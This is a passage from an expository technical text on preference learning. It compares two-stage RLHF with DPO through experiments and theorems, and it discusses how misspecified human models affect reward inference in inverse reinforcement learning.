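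In a later study, *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) found that even a good theory may not help outside the setting it was built for. They described gambles in words instead of numbers. A guaranteed payment of 1, for example, became an option that was appealing for its consistency but unable to offer "any surprisingly high rewards". They trained OpenAI's language model GPT-4o on 900 problems to predict people's choices between such descriptions, and tested it on another 100.

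GPT-4o's error was 0.0121 without BEAST. Adding 20,000 numerical problems labelled by BEAST raised it to 0.0123, a difference too small to mean much with 100 test problems. Adding 935 numerical problems with real human choices reduced it to 0.0110. Using a language model to pick out the features that matter in BEAST, then predicting choices from those features, gave an error of 0.0395. On gambles described in numbers, however, a blend of BEAST and machine learning did slightly better than GPT-4o, with an error of about 0.009 against 0.0104.

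One plausible explanation is that a language model has already learned a lot about people from text, so a simple theory has less to add. The BEAST labels also described a different task. Marantz and Plonsky tested only BEAST, so another theory might have done better.

### Reward models that reason

With language models, a designer can combine the methods, for example by using a reward model to rank new responses and then running DPO on the rankings. A reward model can also generate written reasoning before evaluating a response. Developers call such models "generative" only because they write text, so the theorems about generative learning do not apply to them.

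Reasoning lets the reward model use knowledge that was not in the comparisons. For example, it can solve a maths problem before judging two answers to it. *S2J* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that such models often fail to do this well. Depending on the model, they misjudged between 14% and 37% of the problems they could solve when asked for a solution. With the correct answer in the prompt, they judged about 95% of the answer pairs correctly.

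Sun and colleagues therefore trained a reward model to write its own solution before judging. The model earned half a point for a correct solution and half a point for choosing the preferred answer. After training on 20,000 pairs, its average accuracy on four benchmarks rose from 67% to 73%. The gap between solving and judging also shrank more than twice as much as when they rewarded only the judgement. For tasks without a checkable answer, such as creative writing, they used an ordinary reward model to assess the solution, so the method still partly depends on the kind of model it is meant to improve.

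Reasoning does not settle whose judgement the reward model should follow. Suppose a designer applied this scheme to the user who picked the short wrong answer to eight of ten hard questions. On those eight, the reward model would score highest by endorsing the wrong answer after working out the correct one. Sun and colleagues avoided this problem for maths and factual questions by using pairs whose preferred answer was known to be correct. A designer cannot guarantee that when learning from people's choices on questions those people cannot check.

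### Principles and written values

A language model can also read a set of comparisons and propose principles, in plain words, that would explain them. The designer then keeps the principles that best predict the choices. For the 20 comparisons in the running example, some candidates would do as follows:

| Principle | Choices it predicts correctly |
|---|---|
| Prefer the short answer | 10 of 20 |
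| Prefer the correct answer | 10 of 20 |
| Prefer the correct answer if the user can check it, otherwise the short one | 16 of 20 |
| Prefer the long answer to easy questions and the short answer to hard ones | 16 of 20 |

The last two principles fit equally well, but they disagree about what to do once the user can check hard questions. Extracting principles therefore makes the ambiguity in the data easy to see, though it doesn't remove it. The designer can show both principles to the user and ask which is right, which would be much harder to do with the weights of a neural network.

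Developers can also write down the values they want a system to have and use them in training. For instance, a model can draft an answer, criticise it against those values and revise it, and developers can then train the model on the revisions. In Bayesian terms, the written values act as a prior. When two principles fit people's choices equally well, a statement that correct answers matter more than short ones can break the tie.

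Including reasons may help the assistant in situations that the rules do not cover. Suppose the document tells the assistant to give correct answers even when they are long, because people act on answers they cannot check. If the assistant isn't sure which answer is correct, the rule doesn't help, but the reason suggests telling the user about its doubt. A good test would be to train two copies of a model on the same examples of behaviour, one with the reasons and one with a similar amount of irrelevant text, and compare them in situations that the rules do not cover.

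However, a model may learn the reasons without using them, much as Sun and colleagues' models could solve problems that they misjudged. Written values also depend on the judgment of the people who write them. If a reason is wrong, a model that generalizes well from it will repeat the mistake in more places.

### Choosing the balance

The main objection to combining the two approaches is that a blend can inherit the errors of both. Xue (2008), in *Aspects of generative and discriminative classifiers*, found that Bouchard and Triggs's mixture remains sensitive to mistakes in the generative model. The mixture uses the data less efficiently than a purely generative fit when that model is right, but may do best when it is wrong, provided that the designer finds the right balance. Xue also found that Raina and colleagues' hybrid can do worse than either naive Bayes or logistic regression alone.

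Druck and colleagues had a similar case when they sorted web pages into 38 industries with five labelled pages for each. The blend with two tied sets of parameters was right 28.1% of the time, compared with 30.7% for naive Bayes and 35.8% for its discriminative counterpart, which both used only the labelled pages. Part of the problem was the fitting procedure. Starting it from the discriminative solution raised the blend's accuracy to 37.9%, but the same change lowered its accuracy on another dataset from 81.6% to 72.3%.

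The usual reply is that the designer can choose the balance by testing it on held-out data. If the model of people is bad, the designer will find that a low λ works best, and the blend will do about as well as direct fitting. This works well when labels are plentiful, but it is harder when they are few, which is when a blend has the most to offer. Druck and colleagues point out that a small held-out set gives an unreliable estimate, and that the designer would almost certainly gain more by training on any extra labels. Bishop and Lasserre suggest a Bayesian calculation that sets the balance from the training data alone, so no labels would need to be held out.

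But neither method can set the balance for situations that the data do not include. The economist Annie Liang (2025) explains in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models* that error on held-out data estimates how well a model will do on new data from the same distribution. Marantz and Plonsky's results show how this estimate can mislead. A designer who had tuned a blend on numerical gambles would have relied heavily on BEAST, which was little or no help once the gambles were described in words.

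Suppose the designer in the running example mixes the predictions of a directly fitted policy with those of the human model in which the user wants correct answers but cannot always check them. Held-out data would not help the designer choose the weights, because the two make the same predictions for all 20 comparisons, so every mixture scores the same on any that are held out. But once the user has the checking tool, the human model predicts the correct answer 80% of the time on hard questions and the fitted policy 20%. An even mixture predicts it 50% of the time, no better than chance.

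A few comparisons from the new situation would be far more useful. If the user, with the tool, chose the correct answer in four of five comparisons on hard questions, the evidence would favour the human model by 64 to 1 (4³). The designer only has to know that the tool matters and collect those five comparisons before relying on the blend.

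## Does learning a reward first need less data?

People's judgements are expensive to collect, so it matters whether two-stage RLHF or DPO needs fewer of them. Under the assumptions of Swamy and colleagues' equivalence theorem, both methods produce the same policy, but in most experiments two-stage training does better. Ng and Jordan's log n result does not apply to reward models, so researchers have looked for other explanations of this difference.

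### A gap at every data size

Swamy and colleagues trained Pythia models, a family of small open language models, to summarise online posts. Both routes started from the same model. For the direct route, they ran DPO on human comparisons. For the two-stage route, they fitted a reward model to the same comparisons, had the policy write 25 summaries of each post, and used the reward model to rank them. They then ran DPO on pairs of the highest-ranked and lowest-ranked summaries. Ordinary two-stage RLHF uses a reinforcement learning algorithm such as PPO at this point. Swamy and colleagues used DPO both times so that a better algorithm could not explain any difference in results.

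With GPT-4o as the judge, the two-stage route had a win rate 10 to 12 points higher than the direct route, and the gap stayed about the same regardless of the fraction of comparisons used for training.

How much data a gap in win rate represents depends on how quickly DPO improves with more data. To close a 10-point gap, DPO would need four times as many comparisons if each doubling of the data raised its win rate by 5 points, but about a thousand times as many if each doubling raised it by only 1 point. Either way, the experiment shows that the two-stage route made better use of the comparisons it had.

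Swamy and colleagues also ran the second stage on a policy that had already finished DPO training, and it improved further without any new human judgements. They then tested several possible reasons:

- **More training.** Both routes took the same number of training steps, and the second stage also beat a second pass of DPO over the human comparisons.
- **More examples.** Having the policy practise on nearly three times as many posts barely raised its win rate.
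- **More varied data.** The second stage still helped when all the comparisons were between summaries by the starting model, with GPT-4o choosing the winners.

The two kinds of model did differ in how well they judged summaries. A policy trained with DPO implies a score for each summary, so it can also act as a reward model. A separate reward model predicted people's choices on held-out comparisons more accurately than these scores did, and it was also better at picking the best of many new summaries. But the two models started from the same network and learned from the same data, so this difference also needed an explanation.

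### Simple rewards and complicated policies

Swamy and colleagues return to the argument that a reward is often simpler than the policy that maximises it, as with the robot whose goal took far fewer bits to describe than its table of moves. They think judging a summary is also simpler than writing one.

Swamy and colleagues argue that learning a reward first can need less data even when the reward model and the policy can express the same functions, a case in which the equivalence theorem seems to rule out any advantage for the reward model. Their reason is that neural networks tend to learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, even when they can represent both. Two-stage training can therefore find a simple reward from limited data and then search only the policies that are best for some simple reward. DPO has to search all the policies the network can represent, many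 of which are not best for any simple reward.

Some of their evidence fits this well. A reward model much smaller than the policy picked out good summaries almost as well as one the same size as the policy, and a much larger one did no better. This suggests that judging summaries doesn't require a large network.

They also predicted that the gap would disappear on tasks where judging is as hard as writing, and tested this in two ways. In one test, the summaries were only two words long, so there was little to plan. The second stage raised the win rate by only about 1 point. GPT-4o supplied the comparisons for this test, but that probably doesn't explain the small gain, because the second stage had helped when GPT-4o labelled full-length summaries. Two-word summaries may also leave less room for one method to beat another.

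For the other test, they replaced people's preferences with ROUGE-L, a measure that roughly counts how many of a summary's words appear in the same order in a human-written reference summary. A reward model would need the reference to score a new summary accurately, and a policy that had the reference could simply copy it. The second stage brought no improvement here. An extra round of ordinary DPO helped slightly, so the policy had not reached its limit. This result fits the hypothesis but is weaker support for it than it looks, because the reward model had no way to determine the references for new posts, and a poor reward model would not be expected to help.

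The hypothesis also predicts that the gap will vanish with unlimited data, because enough comparisons would determine the right policy directly. In the experiments, the gap showed no sign of closing, even with the full dataset. Swamy and colleagues think that closing it for summarisation would take far more comparisons than they had, which is plausible but untested.

### Judging without being able to write

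If a policy judges poorly because it must also learn to write, then a policy that can't write correct answers should be bad at judging them. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* using Hamiltonian cycles, which are routes through a network of points that visit each point exactly once and return to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but no known method finds one quickly in every large network.

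They trained Pythia models with a billion parameters on pairs of routes, only one of which was a Hamiltonian cycle. On new networks, the policy-based model picked the correct route 99.3% of the time, and a separate reward model 98.0%. But when asked to generate routes, the same policy produced no correct ones, even for the networks it had trained on.

This is possible because the policy-based score measures how much training has changed a response's probability, not how high the probability is. Suppose the reference policy finds a correct route once in a billion attempts. With β = 1, the chance of producing a correct route only has to rise by a factor of e, to about 2.7 in a billion, for every correct route to score at least 1 point higher than every incorrect one. With β = 0.1, the factor is e^10, or about 22,000, and the policy would still find a correct route only about once in 45,000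 attempts. Razin and colleagues prove a general version of this result.

So a model can learn to judge text without learning to write it. This counts against part of Swamy and colleagues' explanation, which is that policy-based scores are less accurate because the policy has to learn something more complicated.

### Reliance on particular words

Razin and colleagues think that policy-based models judge worse because they rely too much on the exact words of a response. A separate reward model turns the whole response into a list of numbers that largely captures its meaning, then calculates a score from them. Training that raises the score of one response therefore tends to raise the scores of others with a similar meaning.

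A policy, by contrast, assigns a probability to each word in turn, and the probabilities of all possible next words must add up to 1. If people prefer a reply that begins with "Certainly", training makes "Certainly" more likely and the alternatives, including "Sure", less likely on average. The score of a reply that means the same but begins with "Sure" can then fall, even though people would like it just as much.

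Razin and colleagues prove an extreme version of this for one-word responses, assuming that training does not change how the network represents text. The policy-based model then does no better than chance on words not in the training data, while a separate reward model can still judge them correctly if the network represents their meanings well.

Razin and colleagues also tested this on prompts that asked models whether they agreed with a statement. They wrote four replies that expressed agreement, which they treated as preferred, and four that expressed disagreement. After training, both the separate reward models and the policy-based models ranked these replies perfectly. When the researchers paraphrased the replies, the separate reward models still made no mistakes, but the policy-based models were right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right half the time, so training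 had taught the policy-based models to prefer the wrong paraphrases. With only eight replies to learn from, though, the models could rank them correctly by wording alone.

Results on ordinary datasets were more mixed. Razin and colleagues trained six language models, with 1 billion to 8 billion parameters, on either general chat or maths. The table shows how often each kind of model ranked a new pair of responses correctly, averaged over the six language models.

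| Training data | Test data | Separate reward model | Policy-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Similar chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Chat, paraphrased or translated | 66.5% | 60.2% |
| Chat | Maths and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Maths | Similar maths | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Maths | Maths, worded differently | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Maths | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Separate reward models did better on the paraphrases and on the French and Spanish translations, as Razin and colleagues expected, and far better on maths solutions worded differently from those in training. But after training on chat, the policy-based models were about 10 points more accurate on maths and code, and Razin and colleagues do not know why. After training on maths, neither kind of model did much better than chance on chat and code, so their similar scores there are not evidence for either.

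### What the two explanations share

Both groups found that a separate reward model usually judges better than a policy trained on the same comparisons, at least on new examples of the kind it was trained on. They disagree about the cause, and they measured different things. Swamy and colleagues mostly compared the final policies' summaries, whereas Razin and colleagues compared how accurately models ranked existing responses.

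Razin and colleagues accept that the difference in difficulty between judging and writing may help explain why two-stage RLHF produces better policies than DPO, but they deny that it explains the difference in ranking accuracy. They add that DPO's reliance on particular words could also contribute to its weaker results.

The benefit of the second stage almost disappeared for two-word summaries, which is some evidence that Swamy and colleagues are right about the policies. If reliance on particular words were the main problem, it should persist when responses are short, since Razin and colleagues' theorem is about one-word responses. Neither group ran both kinds of test on the same task, so this comparison is only suggestive.

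### When a model is too small

The equivalence theorem also fails when one of the networks cannot represent what it needs to learn. Shi and colleagues analyze this case, assuming unlimited data and perfect training. They evaluate each policy by its average true reward minus the usual penalty for moving away from the reference policy.

| | Reward model can represent the true reward | Reward model cannot represent it |
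|---|---|---|
| **Policy network can represent the best policy** | Both routes do equally well | DPO does at least as well |
| **Policy network cannot represent it** | Two-stage RLHF does at least as well | Either can do better |

If the reward model can represent the true reward and the policy network can represent the best policy, two-stage RLHF and DPO both find the best policy. If only the reward model is too limited, two-stage RLHF trains a capable policy on the wrong reward, while DPO avoids the problem because it has no reward model. If only the policy network is too limited, two-stage RLHF learns the true reward and then finds the best policy the network can represent. DPO instead finds the policy whose implied scores best fit the comparisons, which may be a worse policy.

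If the reward model and the policy are both inadequate, the result depends on whether learning a reward first or using DPO produces better scores. The two methods tie if the reward model and the policy can express exactly the same scores. In that case, a version of DPO that keeps collecting comparisons of the policy's own responses can beat both methods. But Shi and colleagues show that when only the policy is inadequate, DPO may not catch up with learning a reward first, even with a carefully designed way of collecting new comparisons.

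Gopalan, Ray Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show how badly DPO can do with a weak policy network. Their example has three responses, which could be the polite, blunt and rude replies to the student, with rewards of 2, 1 and 0. The policy has a single adjustable number θ and gives the polite, blunt and rude replies in the proportions e^(−θ), e^θ and 1, so it can only make the blunt reply more likely by making the polite one less likely. It starts at θ = 0, where all three are equally likely.

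Suppose that β = 1 and that nearly all the comparisons are between the blunt and rude replies. People prefer the blunt reply, and its reward is 1 higher. Under DPO, the difference between the implied scores of these two replies is exactly θ, so DPO sets θ close to 1. That fits the comparisons almost perfectly, but it makes the polite reply, the best of the three, the least likely. If the comparisons are mostly between blunt and polite replies instead, DPO moves θ in the right direction:

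| Method | Blunt | Polite | Rude | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 1.00 |
| DPO, mostly blunt against rude | 66.5% | 9.0% | 24.5% | 0.85 |
| DPO, mostly blunt against polite | 18.6% | 50.6% | 30.7% | 1.20 |
| Two-stage RLHF with the true rewards | 9.1% | 66.4% | 24.5% | 1.42 |

All the answers here were correct, and more comparisons in the same proportions would not help. Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO chooses the policy whose implied scores best fit the comparisons, with each pair of responses weighted by how often people compared it. If the policy can represent the true reward, the weights make no difference once there is enough data. Otherwise, the result depends on which pairs the designer collected.

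They propose AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable number to the score of each response in the training data. These numbers absorb the part of the reward that the policy can't express, so DPO no longer distorts the policy to fit it. They tested this on an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, using multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. Before training, the model answered 25.4% correctly. After training on general chat comparisons, it answered 27.1% correctly with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. When they trained it on questions from the test's own subjects, it answered 46.6% correctly with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. This suggests that misspecification is a practical problem for DPO. However, they did not run two-stage RLHF on the same questions, so we can't tell how much of the gap between the two routes AuxDPO would close.

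The theory favours DPO when the reward model cannot match the true reward. *Reward Model Learning vs. Direct Policy Optimization* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2024) studies reward models that are weighted sums of features. If the best such sum differs from the true reward by up to ε, the paper's bound on how far two-stage RLHF falls short includes an extra 2ε, however much data there is. In DPO's bound, the designer can shrink the corresponding term by reducing β as the data grow. But this requires a policy class that contains the best policy, which is a strong assumption for a language model.

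### Why a policy must predict the future

The theory doesn't establish which network is more likely to be inadequate in practice. Shi and colleagues argue that it is usually the policy, because a policy has to learn more than a reward model of the same size. A reward model scores a response after reading all of it, whereas a policy writes one word at a time and must choose even the first word based on what is likely to follow.

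To see what this involves, suppose a reply to the student has an opening and an ending. The reward is 2 if the ending is polite and 0 if it is rude, whatever the opening. The reference policy ends politely 50% of the time after "I'm sorry" and 10% of the time after "Look". For the best policy, the value of an opening is

β log( average of e^(reward/β) over the endings the reference policy would write ).

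With β = 1, "I'm sorry" has a value of log(0.5e² + 0.5), or about 1.43, and "Look" has a value of log(0.1e² + 0.9), or about 0.49. The best policy therefore multiplies the odds of "I'm sorry" against "Look" by e^0.94, or about 2.6.

The reward model only has to learn that polite endings are good. The policy also has to learn a value for each opening, so 1,000 possible openings would mean 1,000 values. In a longer reply, it has to learn such values at every word. These values depend on what the reference policy tends to write as well as on people's preferences, so they can be complicated even when the preferences are simple.

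Two-stage RLHF also has to find these values, but it does so in the second stage, by generating many replies and scoring them with the reward model. That takes computing power but no further human judgements. DPO has to learn the values from the comparisons. This difference explains how a second stage can improve a policy without adding any information about people.

It also fits common practice. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, while their largest policy had 175 billion.

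### How many comparisons each route needs

Nika and colleagues calculate how quickly each route improves when nothing is misspecified. They assume that the reward is a weighted sum of d_R features and that the policy depends on d_P features in a similar way. Leaving out constants and the cost of staying close to the reference policy, the policy's average reward falls short of the best possible by about

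two-stage RLHF: √(d_R / n)

DPO: d_P / (βn),

where n is the number of comparisons.

With β fixed, part of DPO's error shrinks in proportion to 1/n. If both methods use d features, this part is smaller than two-stage RLHF's error once n is above d/β², which is 10,000 comparisons for 100 features and β = 0.1. But a fixed β also keeps the policy close to the reference policy, which adds error that does not shrink as n grows. Two-stage RLHF can avoid this added error by setting β to 0 in its second stage. DPO cannot, because the 1/n part of its error has β in the denominator. At best, DPO can reduce β gradually as n grows, which makes its error about √(d_P / n).

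Under these assumptions, the two methods differ only in how many features they use. If the reward depends on 100 features and the policy on 1,000, DPO needs about ten times as many comparisons as learning a reward first to be equally accurate. If the number of features is the same, both methods need about the same amount of data.

Shi and colleagues show that the reward model can have an advantage even when the number of features is the same. They assume that people care about only a small number k of the d available features. Someone choosing a phone, for example, may look only at the price and a few other things. If designers know that most of the features have zero weight, they need far fewer comparisons to estimate the reward. This knowledge doesn't help in the same way when they fit the policy directly, because the values of the policy's openings may depend on all the features.

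Their proof concerns responses of just two words. They measure the average squared error in the predicted difference between two scores, and show that it is of order

reward model: k log d / n

DPO: d / n.

If 50 of 1,000 features matter and there are a million comparisons, the reward model's error is about 50 × 6.9 / 1,000,000, or 0.00035, if we ignore constants. DPO's error is about 1,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.001, nearly three times as large. The reward model would need only about 345,000 comparisons to match the accuracy DPO reaches with a million. This advantage would disappear if more than about 145 features mattered. Shi and colleagues cite an experiment in which effective reward models used between 4.2% and 7.5% of the available features, so 50 in 1,000, or 5%, is a plausible guess.

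That saving is useful, but it depends on finding the 50 features that matter. The estimator behind the k log d / n figure searches for the best set of at most k features, and there are about 10^85 ways to choose 50 features from 1,000. Shi and colleagues also bound the error of a practical method, which penalises large weights instead of limiting the number of features. The bound is of order √(k log d / n), or about 0.019 in this example, far larger than DPO's 0.001.

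The practical method is not necessarily worse, because 0.019 is only an upper limit on its error, but the theorem cannot show that it is better. The upper limit falls below d/n only when n is less than d² / (k log d), or about 2,900 comparisons here. The lower limit on DPO's error holds only when n is at least of order d², or about a million. These ranges never overlap, so the proof establishes an advantage only for the impractical estimator.

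The construction has other limits. It keeps the part of the reward that depends on the second word fixed at its true value, and the proof doesn't directly extend to responses of three or more words. Razin and colleagues object that the reward model has an unusual form and that Shi and colleagues tailored the estimation method to this particular reward. Ordinary reward-model training does not build in the assumption that only a few features matter. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that the construction is specific, but argue that the underlying problem is general, because a policy always has to combine the reward with predictions about how the response will continue.

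The theorem is therefore best read as a precise example of Swamy and colleagues' hypothesis. It shows that a simple reward can have a complicated best policy, which can make direct fitting need more data. It does not establish how much data learning a reward first would save for a real chatbot.

### Tests on GPT-2

Shi and colleagues tested their theory on GPT-2-large, an old OpenAI language model with 774 million parameters, using comparisons of how helpful and safe answers were. For the true reward, they used an existing model that scores harmlessness. They weakened the reward model by training only its last block of layers and its scoring layer, and weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers.

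The results matched the theory. Two-stage RLHF did better than DPO when only the policy was weak, and worse when only the reward model was weak. It also did worse when both were weak, which Shi and colleagues attribute to their reward model being weaker than their policy. The tests used the version of DPO that trains on the policy's own responses, so old data alone doesn't explain why DPO did worse when only the policy was weak. Because the researchers chose which network to weaken, the tests confirm the logic of the four cases but don't show which case applies to a real chatbot.

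To compare data needs directly, they also trained reward models and DPO policies on between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons of answers, once for overall quality and once for safety. The reward models gave more accurate scores than the policies when data were scarce. This result is more relevant to a designer than the theorem, because the reward models used ordinary training and no special method for finding the features that matter. Still, the models were small, and the experiment measured the quality of the scores, not of the final policies.

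### Larger comparisons

Results from larger models are less consistent. Li (2026), in *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, ran about 240 training runs on four sizes of Qwen 2.5, an open model from Alibaba, mostly using grade-school maths problems. At 1.5 billion parameters, models trained with online reinforcement learning solved 58.0% of the problems, and those trained with DPO solved 49.1%. At 0.5 billion parameters, DPO was slightly ahead, with 34.0% against 32.5%. Li did not run reinforcement learning on the two larger sizes.

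Maths answers can be checked automatically, so these results are mainly evidence that training a model on its own answers helps. They provide little evidence on whether learning a reward from people's choices helps. The advantage was also narrow. On harder competition problems, the five methods Li compared at 1.5 billion parameters finished within 0.54 percentage points of each other, and reinforcement learning fell from first place to fourth.

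Some evidence also comes from people's preferences. Zeng and colleagues report that PPO had a higher win rate than DPO on a dataset of conversations, with GPT-4 as the judge. They suggest the reward model helped by scoring responses the policy wrote during training, which the original comparisons did not cover.

A designer may gain more from improving the comparisons than from changing the method. The survey *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) describes an experiment by Ivison and colleagues in which better preference data improved results by 8%, while switching from DPO to PPO improved them by 2.5%. The survey recommends PPO when the comparisons cover few of the situations that matter and the designer has four to eight times as much computation available. It describes DPO as a reasonable choice when the comparisons are good and varied.

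## What happens when the model of the person is wrong?

In the running example, the designer compared two hypotheses about the user, and B ended up with a probability of 99.98%. Under B, the user wants correct answers and falls back on short ones when unable to check. But B had only one rival. Here is another:

- **C:** The user wants correct answers to easy questions and short answers to hard ones, and picks accordingly with probability 0.8.

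C could describe someone who asks easy questions for work and hard ones out of idle curiosity. It gives each of the 20 choices the same probability as B does. If the designer starts by treating A, B and C as equally likely, then after the 20 choices B and C each have a probability of just under 50%, and A has about 0.01%.

More choices of the same kind would never distinguish B from C, because the hypotheses predict different choices only once the user can check answers to hard questions. The table shows how often the user would then pick the assistant's answer to a hard question over the alternative.

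| | If B is true | If C is true |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant assumes B and gives the long correct answer | 80% | 20% |
| Assistant assumes C and gives the short wrong answer | 20% | 80% |

Direct fitting does not avoid this choice, because a policy that keeps giving short answers to hard questions behaves as if C were true.

A designer who keeps both hypotheses at least has a reason to ask the user which is right. The user's behaviour with the tool is also evidence, because someone who wants correct answers has a reason to check the hard questions with it, while someone who only wants short answers can ignore it.

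### Why simplicity does not settle it

Mindermann and Armstrong prove a much more general result. They describe a person as a reward plus a planner, which is a rule that turns any reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and limits. Even if the designer knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, every possible reward fits that behaviour, because for any reward there is a planner that produces the same behaviour.

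Watching the person in more environments, which reduces the usual ambiguity in inverse reinforcement learning, does not help if the planner is unknown. Mindermann and Armstrong also show that, whatever the system does, some reward fits the person's behaviour and makes the system's loss at least half the largest loss possible.

The natural response is to prefer the simplest explanation. Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. They find three absurd explanations that are about as short as any explanation can be:

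- The person wants nothing, and the planner just outputs what they do.
- The person wants exactly what they do. The reward is 1 for each action they take and 0 for any other.
- The person wants to avoid exactly what they do, and always picks the worst option.

Each absurd explanation needs only a program for the person's behaviour and a few extra lines. No explanation can be much shorter than the program for the behaviour, because running the explanation produces the behaviour. A sensible explanation must also specify what counts as a mistake and how strongly each bias acts in each situation. Suppose an absurd explanation adds 100 bits to the program for the behaviour and a sensible one adds 1,000. A prior that halves the probability for each extra bit then gives the absurd explanation 2^900 times the probability of the sensible one.

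Every sensible explanation has a counterpart of about the same length, with the opposite reward and a planner that minimises it. In the running example, the counterpart of B is a user who wants wrong answers but is bad at getting them. A system that acted on this reward would try to give the user the worst answers it could.

Some obvious fixes also fail. Mindermann and Armstrong show that counting a program's running time as well as its length still leaves absurd explanations among the simplest. Limiting the complexity of the reward alone, or of the planner alone, fails because each absurd explanation has one trivial part. Requiring the reward and planner to be about equally complex would exclude all three absurd explanations, but probably not a mixture that uses different ones in different situations.

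Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture, but do not prove, that sensible explanations are longer than absurd ones. They point out that people disagree about what is rational, both between and within cultures, and that nobody has found a simple formula for separating a person's wants from their mistakes. The simplicity results also hold only for a reasonable programming language, since someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character. The argument about opposite rewards is harder to dismiss because it does not depend on the conjecture.

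People nevertheless judge what others want all the time, and they often agree. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity. They call these normative assumptions, because they include views about what counts as reasonable behaviour. Even asking someone what they want requires such an assumption, because the answer is also behaviour, and the designer has to assume that it is reasonably honest and well informed. That assumption is often modest, so the theorem is no reason to give up on inferring values.

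Mindermann and Armstrong also suggest looking at how a person reaches a decision. In their example, Alice has a strong poker hand and calls Bob's bet. She may be calling because she wants to win money and thinks, from the cards, that she probably will, or because she wants to flatter Bob by losing and thinks, from his confident play, that he has the better hand. If her decision depended only on the cards, the first explanation would be much more plausible, although this still assumes that the designer can tell what each step of her reasoning means.

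### Mistakes that the standard models tolerate

Most inverse reinforcement learning avoids this problem by assuming a particular planner. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate work out how wrong that planner can be before the inferred reward is wrong too. They assume unlimited data and study the three most common models of a person:

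| Model | Assumption about the person | Mistakes it tolerates |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | Always takes a best action | None |
| Boltzmann | Takes each action with probability proportional to e^(β × value of the action) | The wrong β |
| Maximum causal entropy | Balances reward against keeping behaviour varied | The wrong weight on variety |

The last column applies if the designer wants the inferred reward to rank all policies correctly. If only the best policy matters, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of errors, as long as the person takes every action sometimes and the best action most often. This covers a good driver with occasional lapses, but not the user in the running example if B is true, because that user picks the worse answer to most hard questions.

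None of the three models is robust to a mistake about the person's discount factor, which sets how much less they care about later rewards, or about how the environment responds to actions. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between two rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where a small difference guarantees that a system can safely optimise one in place of the other. However small the mistake, the inferred reward can differ from the true one by 0.5 or more, which they describe as very large.

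The cause is the same as when a reward fails to transfer to a new environment. The data cannot rule out added terms in V, however large, that cancel only under the designer's assumptions. For example, if a person's discount factor is 0.99 but the designer assumes 0.98, and the system then plans with 0.99, each step leaves behind 0.01 times the average V of the next situation. If V is 1,000 in one situation, the leftover for reaching it is 10. If the true reward is never above 1, the system may try to reach that situation whether or not the person wants it to.

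Designers are likely to make this kind of mistake, because all three models assume a constant discount factor, while Skalse and Abate cite extensive evidence that people discount hyperbolically, like the viewer who planned an early night and then stayed up. However, the theorem covers the worst case, and an algorithm biased towards small numbers would be unlikely to choose a V of 1,000. Skalse and Abate say their analysis changes little when the designer can rule out some rewards in advance, so a designer who relies on this defence should check that it works for the rewards in question.

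Skalse and Abate also prove that small errors in the observed behaviour can badly distort the inferred reward. Under the Boltzmann model with β = 1, a person who values X 0.001 more than Y picks X 50.025% of the time, and one who values it 0.001 less picks it 49.975% of the time. A tiny error in the observed frequency can therefore reverse the inferred preference. This result is less worrying, because the proof relies on people who are almost indifferent between all their options, and Skalse and Abate accept that such people are unlikely.

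### When small errors stay small

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) are more optimistic in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, though they also begin with a worst case. They measure the error in the human model by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between what the person does and what the model predicts. For any set of demonstrations with continuous actions, such as how far to turn a steering wheel, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts in every situation, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half its largest possible value.

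This hypothetical person has an extreme liking for a tiny range of actions around each one in the data. The ranges are so narrow that they barely affect the divergence, but they contain every action the designer saw. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely to exist, since the bias would have to fall exactly on the actions the designer happened to see.

They then give a condition that rules out cases like this, called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising some part of the reward makes an action less attractive, raising it further must not make the action attractive again. For instance, someone who already prefers chocolate to vanilla should not switch to vanilla because chocolate gets even better. Under this condition,

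average squared error in the reward ≤ (2/c) × average divergence,

where c measures how strongly the condition holds. If c is 0.5 and the divergence is 0.01, the average squared error is at most 0.04, which corresponds to a typical error of 0.2. Halving the divergence halves the bound, so a better model of the person gives a better guarantee.

Even someone who makes almost no mistakes can violate the condition, so the designer cannot take it for granted. Hong and colleagues give an example on a 3 × 3 grid, where moving up is best if an unknown reward is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not if it is between 4 and 6.

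The guarantee can also be too weak to use. Hong and colleagues bound the divergence caused by getting a person's discount factor wrong. With five actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.98 and 0.97, their bound comes to about 167, which a model could satisfy while being wrong about nearly everything the person does.

Their experiments are more encouraging. In three small grid worlds, a simulated person could head for a distant goal worth 3 or stop at a nearer point worth 1, and moves went in the wrong direction 30% of the time. The researchers made the person either underestimate this risk or care too little about later rewards, while the model assumed neither bias. The error in the inferred value of the goal grew gradually as the model got worse.

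Hong and colleagues also asked 10 people to play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft on a pad. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before moving far enough sideways. The researchers trained a network to imitate the players and used it as a stand-in for a real person. They then tried to infer the pad's position using models that ranged from a near-perfect pilot to this network. The closer the model was to the network, the smaller the error in the inferred position.

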